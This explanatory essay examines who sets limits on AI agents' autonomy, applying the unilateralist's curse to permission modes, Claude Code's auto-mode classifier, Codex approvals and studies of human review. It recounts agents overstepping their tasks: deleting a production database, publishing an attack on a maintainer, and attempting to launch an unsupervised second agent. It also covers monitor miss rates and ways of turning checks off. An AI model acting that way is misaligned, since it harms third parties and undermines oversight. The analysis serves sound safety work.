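# Provider limits on AI agent autonomy and the unilateralist's curse

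## The unilateralist's curse and the decision to let an AI agent act alone

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it run commands on a computer, edit files, send email and buy things. The user chooses how much of this it may do without asking first. Suppose two programmers, Ines and Paul, both have publishing rights to the same free software library and use the same agent. Ines has it stop before every command so she can read what it is about to run. Paul finds the interruptions tiresome and has switched them off. If Paul's agent wipes a folder on his laptop, only he is harmed. But if it publishes a faulty version of the library, everyone who installs the update gets the fault, however carefully Ines checks her own agent's commands.

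Ines and Paul made different delegation decisions, which are choices about what an agent may do without a person approving it first. When many people can each take an action that affects everyone, the action is taken more often than is best, because the person who most overrates it goes ahead. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The companies that supply the models can counter it because they also decide what agents may do, through settings, usage policies, identity checks and limits that no user can change. Each of these controls moves some decisions from users to a company. Whether that is better depends on how much risk those decisions pose to other people and how well the company makes them.

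### Agents and the ways to reach them

A chatbot mostly does harm when a person acts on its output, for instance by running malicious code it wrote. An agent can do harm directly, as Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used agents. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, likewise treat the ability to act as the important difference between agents and earlier generative models.

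An agent combines a model with agent software, often called a harness, which gives the model its tools and determines when to ask for approval. The software's permission mode is the setting that determines which actions need approval and who or what gives it. The provider is the company that runs the model and sells access to it. Some customers use the provider's own product. Others connect their own software to the model through an interface called the API, or buy access from a reseller such as a cloud platform. An open-weight model doesn't need a provider, because its developer has published the parameters and anyone with the hardware can run it.

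Providers could conceivably limit agents centrally because many agents depend on a few models. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. Their sample covered products available to the public at the end of 2025 and excluded those that companies build for internal use, so the finding doesn't measure how much agent activity runs on these three families.

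Users differ about as much as Ines and Paul. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. It also reports that 62% of users have either used that mode or told the software to stop asking about shell commands. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported from an earlier Anthropic study that new users let everything through automatically in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users grant more freedom.

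Without explicit rules, whether an agent asks before acting depends on the model's own tendency to ask, which is erratic. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 scenarios in which they could act, ask permission, ask for missing information or refuse. Rewording a question without changing its meaning shifted how often a model acted by up to 52.5 percentage points. Every model also stopped to ask less often when carrying out the task with tools than when only judging a proposed action. The same models followed explicit rules almost perfectly, so it matters a good deal who writes those rules.

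### Why one optimist is enough

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) give the standard account of the curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagine a group in which any member can undertake an initiative that significantly affects others, even if the rest of the group disagrees. They call the members "agents", but this section calls them "deciders" to avoid confusion with AI agents. Every decider wants what is best for everyone and judges independently whether the initiative would be good. Some overestimate its value and some underestimate it, with no bias on average. If the initiative is harmful, most deciders will see this and refrain, but the harm still occurs if even one goes ahead.

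One of their historical examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia, which many people could have done in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 one grazier, Thomas Austin, had a dozen or two brought from England for hunting. He expected little harm and needed nobody else's agreement, but the rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The arithmetic is short. Let *p* be the probability that any one decider wrongly judges a harmful action to be worth taking, and let *n* be the number of deciders. All of them refrain with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability that at least one acts is

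1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose the action is Paul's, letting an agent publish to the shared library unread, and suppose that *p* is 1%. If one person holds publishing rights, the risk that somebody makes the mistake is 1%. With ten people it is 9.6%, and with 500 it is 99.3%. No individual has become any more careless along the way. (The size of *p* itself depends on how harmful the action is and how widely people's estimates scatter.)

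This model fits delegation decisions imperfectly. The formula gives the chance that the thing happens at least once, which is the right quantity when one act does all the damage, as with the rabbits. Many harms from agents come one victim at a time, and for those the expected number of mistakes, *n* times *p*, is more informative (five among 500 people). The model also assumes that the initiative has the same value whoever undertakes it, but a programmer who runs automatic tests before each release takes a smaller risk with Paul's setting than Paul does. Finally, the deciders must err independently. People who follow the same bad advice tend to go wrong together, so the formula overstates the chance that at least one of them does.

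*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains the idea through auctions, where economists call it the winner's curse. Each bidder has a private and partial estimate of the item's worth. The winner is the bidder whose estimate was most overoptimistic, and so has quite possibly paid too much. The simplest defence is to bid less than one's estimate. Bostrom and colleagues draw the same parallel, but note that a bidder wants a purchase that is good for herself, while the unilateralist is trying to do good for everyone.

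Armstrong accepts the argument but doubts that it often matters in practice, because institutions already catch many individual errors. He argues that a researcher whose computer screening turns up a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on, since the later stages of drug development exist to detect such problems. He thinks the curse deserves attention where no such stages exist, namely for rare but extreme harms, in badly regulated areas and with new technologies. In 2016 he said that future AI fell under all three, and explicitly excluded the AI of the time. His drug example also suggests asking, for any grant of autonomy, what safeguards stand between the agent's action and the people it could hurt. Paul's setting is much less dangerous if another maintainer must sign off on each release of the library.

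### Moving the decision to someone else

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in such a situation should become less likely to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's tendency to act too often. They describe three models for doing this.

Under *collective deliberation*, the deciders share their data and reasoning before anyone acts. This is feasible for ten maintainers of a library, but not for millions of users who cannot identify one another. According to the paper, people also often still disagree after sharing everything.

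The *meta-rationality* model asks each decider to correct his own estimate. Paul would ask what his setting is worth on the assumption that he is the most optimistic of everyone with publishing rights, because his choice changes the outcome only in that case. He can do this without communicating with the others, but he has to notice that he is in this situation and have some idea how many others share it. According to the paper, the full calculation is probably too hard for real people in most cases.

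*Moral deference* lets everyone keep their own opinion but changes who may act on it. The paper's slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". The group might follow existing law, hold a majority vote or let one member decide. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would work in the narrow sense that the outcome would depend on one fallible judgement, so the risk in the formula would fall back to *p*. But the rule offers no protection if that person has poor judgement.

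Provider limits are a form of moral deference. When a provider blocks its agent from publishing software without approval, Paul may still think the precaution silly, but he no longer makes the decision. A voluntary norm works only on people who know about it and follow it, while a fixed limit, which the user cannot change, also binds people who have never heard of the curse. A default, the setting that applies when the user chooses nothing, is weaker because it affects only users who leave it unchanged.

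Handing the decision to firms still leaves several deciders. Bostrom and colleagues observe that if everyone defers to national law on a cross-border matter, the curse reappears among nations, because the government that most favours an action is the most likely to permit it. Similarly, if five providers set their own limits independently and each has the same 1% chance of wrongly permitting something, the chance that at least one permits it is 4.9%, and users who want it can switch to that provider. This is still far below 99.3%. But that figure holds only if a firm judges as well as an ordinary user and cares as much about strangers, and a company that sells agents has commercial reasons to judge differently.

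The curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can spoil an initiative that needs everyone's cooperation. Bostrom and colleagues cite vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. A useful agent task may need the consent of the model's provider, a reseller and the maker of the agent software. If each can forbid it, the most pessimistic of them decides, so layered controls block good uses too often even when every firm means well.

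There are older objections to conformity itself. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. They also discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its argument on this record, and notes that the 2016 paper dropped an awkward passage about Galileo from an earlier version. That earlier version, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), raises another objection that is more relevant to AI providers, which is that conformity may help already powerful groups coordinate and gain more power. Its example is a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom can wreck it by leaving, so society is better off if they do not learn to defer to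 one another. The worry about adding to already concentrated power also applies to a handful of AI companies, although they are not a cartel of that kind.

The 2016 paper answers that successful mavericks may be better remembered than failed ones, and that strong pressure to conform may once have held people back enough to offset the curse. Central limits are therefore easiest to justify where people are not already too cautious. For AI agents, the evidence is mixed. The share of sessions that start with permission prompts bypassed does not suggest that users are too cautious. But The Decoder reports Anthropic's view that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, which would mean that many users hold back too much. Anthropic profits from heavier use, so its view needs independent support.

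### Whose harm counts

The unilateralist's curse applies to a grant of autonomy only when the harm falls on others. If a user lets an agent run unsupervised and loses his own files, he bears the loss himself, and the same is true of each user if a thousand do this. A provider may have good reasons to protect customers from such losses, but a control that prevents only these losses does not address the curse.

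Severity is a poor guide to which cases qualify. When Anthropic reviewed Claude Code sessions, it graded harm from 0 (such as an overwritten scratch file) to 10 (company-wide and irreversible, such as a leak of all of a company's source code). A leak of only a small firm's own code could score 10 without harming anyone outside the firm. Deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and whether this harms outsiders depends on whose data the rows held.

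Real incidents often combine harms that fit the unilateralist's curse with harms that don't. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written summary in the organisation's incident monitor, describes an agent that misinterpreted a routine task at PocketOS, which runs a rental management platform. The outage lasted 30 hours. The curse covers the harm to PocketOS's customers, who had no say in how much freedom the agent had, but not PocketOS's own losses.

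Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python charting library. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an agent called MJ Rathbun, and a post of about 1,100 words attacking him then appeared on the agent's blog. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and described the project as a "social experiment" in contributing to open-source software, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh published the operator's statement in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator claimed to have supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words, usually along the lines of "you respond, dont ask me", and not to have read the post before it went up. The operator's one precaution, running the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, protected the operator's personal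 data but did not protect Shambaugh.

Nobody has verified the operator's story. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. The incident is an instance of the curse only in the most likely case, where an operator who meant no harm gave the agent a freedom that harmed a stranger. If the operator ordered the attack, it was misuse.

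The operator had also switched between models from several providers, so that no one company had the full picture, and run them in OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that none of those providers controlled. Any limit a provider announces therefore raises three questions. Once it is in force, who actually decides what the agent may do without asking? How much of the risk to other people does it remove? How many decisions to delegate does it not cover, because the user is using another provider, another company's software or a model on their own machine?

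## How to find out who sets an agent's limits

To find out who decides what an agent may do, you can start with a question about one specific action, such as "Will Claude Code push to this repository without asking me?" A general question like "Does Claude Code ask before acting?" has no single answer, because the software treats editing a file, pushing code to a shared repository and deleting a home directory differently. For a specific action, you can look for the rule that determines the answer, then find out who wrote it and who could change it.

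The rule can sit at any of five layers. The table lists them for Claude Code, from the provider's end to the user's.

| Layer | Who sets the rule? | Who can reverse it? | Who can see what happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's training | Anthropic | Anthropic, by training a new model | Anyone who tests the model's behaviour |
| The provider's servers | Anthropic | Anthropic | Whoever runs the server; the user sees the verdict |
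| The agent software's default | Anthropic | The administrator or the user | The user, in the status bar |
| The organisation's administrator | The administrator | The administrator | The administrator; employees may notice a missing option |
| The user's setting | The user | The user, unless the administrator has locked it | The user; others only if records leave the machine |

Training matters most where no explicit rule applies, because the model then decides whether to ask for review, and it does so inconsistently. Some products deliberately let users leave that decision to the model. *Agent modes settings*, an unofficial copy of the documentation for Google's programming tool Antigravity, lists an "Agent Decides" option between one that always asks for review and one that never does.

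The next layer is easy to overlook because the user never installs it. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, Claude Code can have a server do this reviewing, and Claude Code denies any action for which the server returns no verdict. Anthropic can also switch auto mode off from its servers, and a session that receives this answer cannot use auto mode again. Users can change one setting to move the review back to requests from their own copy of Claude Code, and another to change which model does the reviewing.

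Claude Code's default mode depends on how someone runs it and on their organisation's account. Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in a terminal or in the VS Code editor start in auto mode, in which review is automatic, on every plan. The exception is organisations whose accounts have Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Their interactive sessions start in Manual mode, in which most edits, shell commands and network use need approval. Sessions that a script starts, such as a company's overnight job, also begin in Manual mode.

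Users can change the mode by pressing Shift+Tab or by starting the program with a flag. A project's settings file cannot put a session into auto mode or turn off the checks, so a stranger's repository cannot do either when a user opens it.

### Four kinds of control

You can judge how binding a rule is, which the layer alone doesn't show, by asking what a user who disagrees with the rule would have to do to get around it.

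- **Default:** he picks another setting. Claude Code's starting mode is a default, and leaving it takes one keypress.
- **Contractual rule:** he breaks it. If a usage policy forbids something, nothing stops him at that moment, but he may lose his account if the provider finds out.
- **Identity check:** he proves who he is or meets some other condition, and the restriction no longer applies to him.
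- **Fixed limit:** he has no way round it within the product. He has to use a different one.

The same control can be a fixed limit for one person and an adjustable setting for another. If an administrator disables auto mode for her company, her employees can't turn it back on, but she can.

Some controls also look more binding than they are. Claude Code stops automatic review and goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks an action 3 times in a row or 20 times in total. Neither users nor administrators can change these numbers. But the user can approve the next action, which resumes auto mode, or leave auto mode altogether. The numbers are fixed, while the amount of freedom the agent gets is not. Reaching the limit in fact returns the decision to the user. (If a script started the session and there is nobody to ask, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on with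 its work.)

Anthropic's server switch has a similar effect. When the company turns auto mode off, sessions that would have used it start in Manual mode. The switch lets Anthropic withdraw its reviewer, but it doesn't stop anyone from starting a session in bypassPermissions, the mode that turns off permission prompts and safety checks.

Even that mode normally asks before running a command that would delete the user's whole home directory, or refuses to run it. This protection is a default that users can remove, though it is inconvenient to do so. Since version 2.1.311, they can remove it by setting a variable called CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS before they start the program.

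### One action under four arrangements

Suppose Paul, the programmer who dislikes interruptions, asks Claude Code to fix some failing tests in the shared library. To speed things up, the agent tries to start a second agent with permission checks turned off. If the command runs, the second agent could do things the first would have needed approval for, including publishing a faulty release.

In Manual mode, Claude Code shows Paul the command and waits for him to decide. If he has written a rule that allows every shell command, he sees no prompt, because he already made the decision when he wrote the rule.

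**Under automatic review**, the classifier blocks the command. Anthropic's list of actions to block by default includes launching an agent that runs without human approval or without a sandbox, an enclosure that restricts what a program can reach. Claude Code also suspends Paul's blanket rule while he stays in auto mode. A narrow rule still applies, so a script Paul had specifically approved could presumably start the second agent.

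Anthropic sets the default by blocking the action, but Paul can override it if he insists. If he tells the agent to go ahead and names both the action and what makes it dangerous, the classifier can treat this as approval for that one action. Some blocks stay in place whatever he says, but he can then leave auto mode and approve the command at an ordinary prompt.

The block does not cover the helper agents that Claude Code runs within a session. The classifier reads a helper's task before it starts, applies the same rules to its actions and reviews its final report. A helper's own configuration cannot give it a looser mode. Paul can still divide the work among several agents, as long as they all stay under review.

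**With checks off**, the second agent starts immediately. Paul allowed this when he launched the session, probably without thinking of this case. Any rule that specifically forbids the command would still block it, and his administrator could have disabled the mode.

**In a customer's own software on the API**, Claude Code's modes and its list of blocked actions don't apply. Suppose Paul's employer has built its own agent and buys only the model from Anthropic. The model produces a request to run the command, and the developer who wrote the employer's program decides whether the program runs it. Anthropic can still influence the outcome through the model's training, its contract with the employer and any checks on its servers.

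Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, falls between these cases. Its sessions start in Manual mode and deny any call that needs approval unless the developer supplies a rule or code to grant it. That code can approve everything.

Other companies add their own reviewers. Snowflake, a data company, describes in *Permission modes* an auto mode in which a classifier checks the agent's actions, and the user gets a normal prompt if the classifier fails. In the programming tool Cursor, automatic review depends on which models a team allows, so an administrator choosing models may unknowingly change who approves commands. According to Cursor's *Run modes*, blocking Claude 4.5 Haiku can disable automatic review even where the team's settings permit it, and members then fall back on a list of allowed commands.

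### Codex and Gemini in Android Studio

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has different defaults. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox that limits which files and networks the agent can reach, and an approval policy that determines when it must ask to exceed those limits. In a folder under version control, Codex by default edits files and runs commands without asking, but it has no network access and cannot write outside that folder. If it needs more access, it asks the user. Paul's second agent would need the network to reach its model, so Codex would probably stop and ask him.

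Claude Code starts interactive sessions with a classifier reviewing the agent's actions, while Codex starts with the user reviewing them. OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), a Chinese-language page from September 2026, describes the same preference for user review in the ChatGPT desktop app. The mode that asks for approval is always available, but automatic review and full access each appear in the menu only after the user enables them in the settings.

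Before OpenAI introduced automatic review in April 2026, users had to choose between frequent approvals and full access (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The reviewer considers only requests to cross the sandbox boundary, so nobody reviews what the agent does inside the sandbox. After 3 denials in a row, or 10 among the last 50 reviews in a turn, Codex stops the turn, whereas Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

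OpenAI publishes the reviewer's default policy, and users can replace it with their own text unless their company has set a policy, which takes precedence. Overriding a single decision is harder. Paul could approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial.

In Android Studio, Google's program for writing Android apps, the user approves the agent's actions, but Google decides how much each approval covers. According to Google's *Manage agent permissions*, the agent asks before doing anything the user has not already approved, and the user can choose "Allow" or "Always allow". Approving a broad permission, such as writing files, also approves all related tools. If the agent already has read access, common commands such as *grep*, which searches text, run without a prompt.

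These settings change quickly, so anyone comparing products should record the version and date. OpenAI's June documentation includes an approval policy called "untrusted", which makes the agent ask before running anything beyond known-safe read operations. By the end of August, *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), a post on an independent blog, reported that OpenAI had retired it.

### When the administrator decides

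An organization's administrator, rather than the user or the provider, can set some of an agent's limits. Anthropic reports that Garner Health used managed settings, which let an administrator configure Claude Code centrally, to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. The company's development process had previously depended on hand-written lists of permitted commands. If the new default is a mistake, it affects every employee.

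Garner Health's choice is still a default. An employee can override it with a flag at launch or switch modes during a session, unless the administrator has also disabled the alternatives. Claude Code lets administrators disable auto mode and bypassPermissions separately. Disabling only auto mode could backfire, since an employee who loses automatic review and dislikes prompts can still turn the checks off with bypassPermissions.

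OpenAI's *Managed configuration* separates the two kinds of control. Users cannot override "requirements". They can change "managed defaults" during a session, but Codex restores them at the next start. An administrator can require automatic review, so that employees no longer approve eligible requests themselves. OpenAI applies requirements to its own staff, and its *Running Codex safely* shows a configuration that keeps Codex inside the sandbox and a network policy that blocks some destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

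A limit that users cannot override may still not apply if the software fails to load it, so it is worth checking what happens in that case. Codex, for example, can fetch an organisation's requirements from OpenAI's service, but if the fetch fails and it has no valid saved copy, it continues without them.

Codex can export a log that shows whether each approval or denial came from the user or from the configuration, but this export is off by default. Without it, an administrator may know the policy but have no central record of how often employees' own approvals decided what the agent could do.

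### Levels of autonomy

The layers show who decides, but not how much the user still has to do. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) describe the user's involvement through five roles. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without that involvement. They argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, so a very capable agent can still consult its user before every step.

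They illustrate the roles with a single request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States:

1. As an **operator**, the user plans and directs the research, and the agent helps on demand, for example by summarising a page.
2. As a **collaborator**, the user divides the work with the agent and can take over its part at any time.
3. As a **consultant**, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. He can ask for changes but may have no way to take over.
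4. As an **approver**, the user hears from the agent only when it needs something, such as a password or consent to a consequential action.
5. As an **observer**, the user can read the logs and press an emergency stop, but cannot otherwise intervene.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the scale to help sort companies' internal agents by risk, and calls for stricter governance at higher levels.

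The scale measures only the user's involvement. For questions about the unilateralist's curse, we also need to know who decides in the user's place, because the level alone doesn't show the risk to other people. In Claude Code, both auto mode and bypassPermissions bring the user close to the observer's role, although the user can still interrupt and give instructions, so the scale would place the two modes near each other. But in auto mode a classifier stops Paul's agent from launching an unsupervised copy, while nothing stops it in bypassPermissions.

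Feng and colleagues also propose *autonomy certificates*, which would state the highest level at which an agent can operate with a given model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. An outside body, which could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company, would run its own tests and either issue the certificate or ask for changes. The developer would need to renew the certificate after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment.

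The paper suggests first testing the agent on a set of tasks without help. An agent that reaches the pass mark is level 5. Otherwise, a user becomes more involved in each round until the agent passes, and the involvement it needed determines its level. This test seems to measure capability as well as autonomy, although the paper says evaluators should measure the two separately. A reckless agent that never asks permission but often fails might receive a low level because it needs so much help.

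Changeable modes also complicate certification. A certificate for Claude Code would have to cover bypassPermissions, since any user can start a session in that mode unless an administrator has blocked it. The resulting high autonomy level would be a poor description of the product at a company that had blocked the mode, so that company would need a certificate for its own configuration. It would also have to renew the certificate when an update changed how permissions work. Feng and colleagues would allow a faster procedure for minor updates, but someone would still have to judge which updates are minor. Anthropic's change to the starting mode, for example, added no tools but changed who reviews an agent's actions.

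## How to judge a default: Claude Code's move from manual approval to automatic review

A new default should be judged against what people who don't change their settings actually did under the old one, which may differ from what the designers intended. Claude Code is a useful case because Anthropic changed its default in 2026, from asking the user for approval to having a classifier review actions, and published figures on both.

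### From opt-in to default

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, Claude Code by default asked for approval before every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called this default "purposefully conservative." Anthropic released the new mode as an early research preview for testing, first to customers on the Team plan, with Enterprise and API customers due to follow within days. Customers had to turn it on themselves. Anthropic still advised them to use it in isolated environments and warned that the classifier might allow a risky action if the user's intent was ambiguous or if Claude knew too little about the surrounding systems.

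On 7 August Anthropic announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Hall (2026) confirmed the switch that day in *PSA*, a notice on the news site 9to5Mac. The mode stayed optional for the time being for Enterprise customers and for people who used Claude Code through the API or a cloud platform, which gave administrators time to evaluate it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026).

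In late October Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By 12 November, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions also started in auto mode on every plan and through every cloud provider. That date comes from the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an independent manual whose checks of the software found the new default on three plans in August and on all of them in November.

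Scripted sessions and organisations with the HIPAA configuration remain exceptions. Sessions on older models such as Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also start in Manual mode, because those models don't support auto mode. Users who had already saved a different starting mode keep it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code shows those on the individual and Team plans a single prompt offering to change it.

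The exception for saved settings matters most for judging the change, because it limits the new default to people who had never chosen a mode. Paul had switched his prompts off, so the new default didn't apply to him unless he accepted it when it was offered. Ines read every command before it ran, but if she had relied on the old default without saving it, her next session started in auto mode with a notice at the top.

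### What the classifier reviews

Many of an agent's actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code lets the agent search and read files, and edit most files in the project folder, without any review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March, justifies the unreviewed edits on the grounds that users can inspect them afterwards through version control. Edits to sensitive project files, such as those that configure the agent, still need review. The first time the agent reads something outside the folder, Claude Code asks the user.

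Shell commands, web requests, edits outside the project and calls to other services mostly go to the classifier, unless the user has written a narrow rule that covers them. In the March version, the classifier worked in two stages. The first gave a quick yes or no and leaned towards blocking. If it flagged an action, the second reasoned step by step and made the final decision.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the actions the agent proposes. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removes the contents of files and web pages, because an attacker could plant instructions there. The classifier therefore lacks some useful evidence. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" on a shared computer cluster and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the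 name up or invented it.

The classifier checks the action against a list of things to block, then against exceptions, and then against what the user asked for. The March list had more than twenty rules, covering destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code), and the agent started deleting branches from the shared server. The classifier should block this because the request was vague, the deletion was permanent, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

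When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason, along with an instruction to find a safer method and not to work around the block. The user gets a notification and can approve the action from a list of recent blocks. If the classifier keeps blocking actions, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

Review therefore rarely ends with a block, since the agent's next attempt may need judging too. Software practitioners who took part in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described a kind of overreach that permission checks miss, in which the agent did more than they had asked while staying inside the workspace they had opened to it. Auto mode would let most such edits through without review.

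The classifier mainly checks whether the user authorised an action, and this is the design feature that matters most for the unilateralist's curse. The check catches an agent that exceeds its instructions, including in ways that would hurt other people. Anthropic reports that the classifier stopped one of its own agents from killing processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster, which would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. But if Paul wants his agent to do something that is bad for everyone else, he can often approve it himself. One exception is sending code or secrets to an outside party, which the classifier should never approve.

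Auto mode is aimed at careless delegation, where someone grants an agent freedom without foreseeing what it will do. It does much less to restrain an optimist who knows exactly what he is asking the agent to do.

### The March test

Anthropic first tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of them, or about 40. Anthropic also collected 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. Employees had refused some of these at the time, and someone had flagged the others later. The classifier missed 17% of the 52, or about nine.

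With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%, even if the cases were a random sample. They also include only overreach that somebody noticed, and the classifier might miss a larger share of the actions that employees missed. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, a larger but less realistic set.

The two-stage design gave up some safety for convenience. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions, but it blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. Adding the second stage cut the wrong blocks to about a twentieth of that rate but more than doubled the misses. A team whose agent can reach a payment system might prefer to use the first stage alone. Users can edit the lists of what to trust, block and exempt, but the rest of the classifier's instructions are the same for everyone, so Anthropic in effect chose the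 balance for all of them.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

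Auto mode did much worse in an outside stress test that used deliberately ambiguous tasks. In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the miss rate reached 81% and 36.8% of actions fell outside what the classifier reviews, according to the summary in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026). Ji and colleagues published in April, so their result doesn't cover Anthropic's later improvements, and everyday requests are presumably clearer than theirs. Still, their test suggests that the miss rate depends heavily on how precisely people tell their agents what they want.

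In March Anthropic wrote that auto mode is a substantial improvement for someone who runs the agent with all checks off, but "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every approval prompt, and "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes systems. Five months later it made auto mode the default for both kinds of user. Whether that was justified depends on how many users were reading their approval prompts.

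### How carefully people approve

In August Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. This rate alone doesn't show that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if one in a thousand were dangerous. Anthropic's comparison with plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a task, so they evidently do read some of what they approve, although a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command.

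Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they had grown less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent's actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide (a few reports had both problems). For instance, a prompt for the command *python3 setup.py* looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file.

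To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on a coding study in a test environment, and they knew someone was evaluating them but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing harmful could run. The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Tiredness seems to have made testers less careful, since they refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

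Anthropic also reports how often the tester and the classifier disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column shows how much a second reviewer would have helped. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. A human reviewer who paid as little attention as these testers did would have added almost nothing.

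It is less certain that real users pay so little attention. The testers had no stake in the code, while a developer who could lose a week of work may check a command that deletes files more carefully. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, which suits a classifier with a list of dangerous things to block. The misses in March mostly concerned what the user had consented to, and the experiment didn't test that kind of judgement. Anthropic commissioned the study and reported it when announcing the change that the study supports.

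People did far better in an independent experiment. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach.

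Several differences could explain the gap between 13.6% and 59.6%. More than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment were overreach, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones, and people tend to miss things they rarely see. Yan's participants also made only 18 decisions, and they read plain descriptions with prices and recipients instead of shell commands. The two studies also measured different things. Overreach in Yan's experiment included an unrequested phone call to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome and 30 of the 34 people in this group approved.

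In Yan's second group, a model allowed 8 actions by itself and passed the other 10, including all 7 that overreached, to the participant. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, so cutting the number of prompts nearly in half did not make them noticeably more alert. (Auto mode differs because its classifier blocks actions itself.) A third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the overreach they were prompted about. They stopped only about 40% of the overreach overall, yet they felt no less in control than the other groups.

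Together, these studies support Anthropic's claim that ordinary prompts get little scrutiny in long coding sessions, but they don't show that people are incapable of scrutiny. A rare prompt that plainly describes a consequence may still be worth having, particularly for an action that could hurt someone else.

### Harm in real sessions

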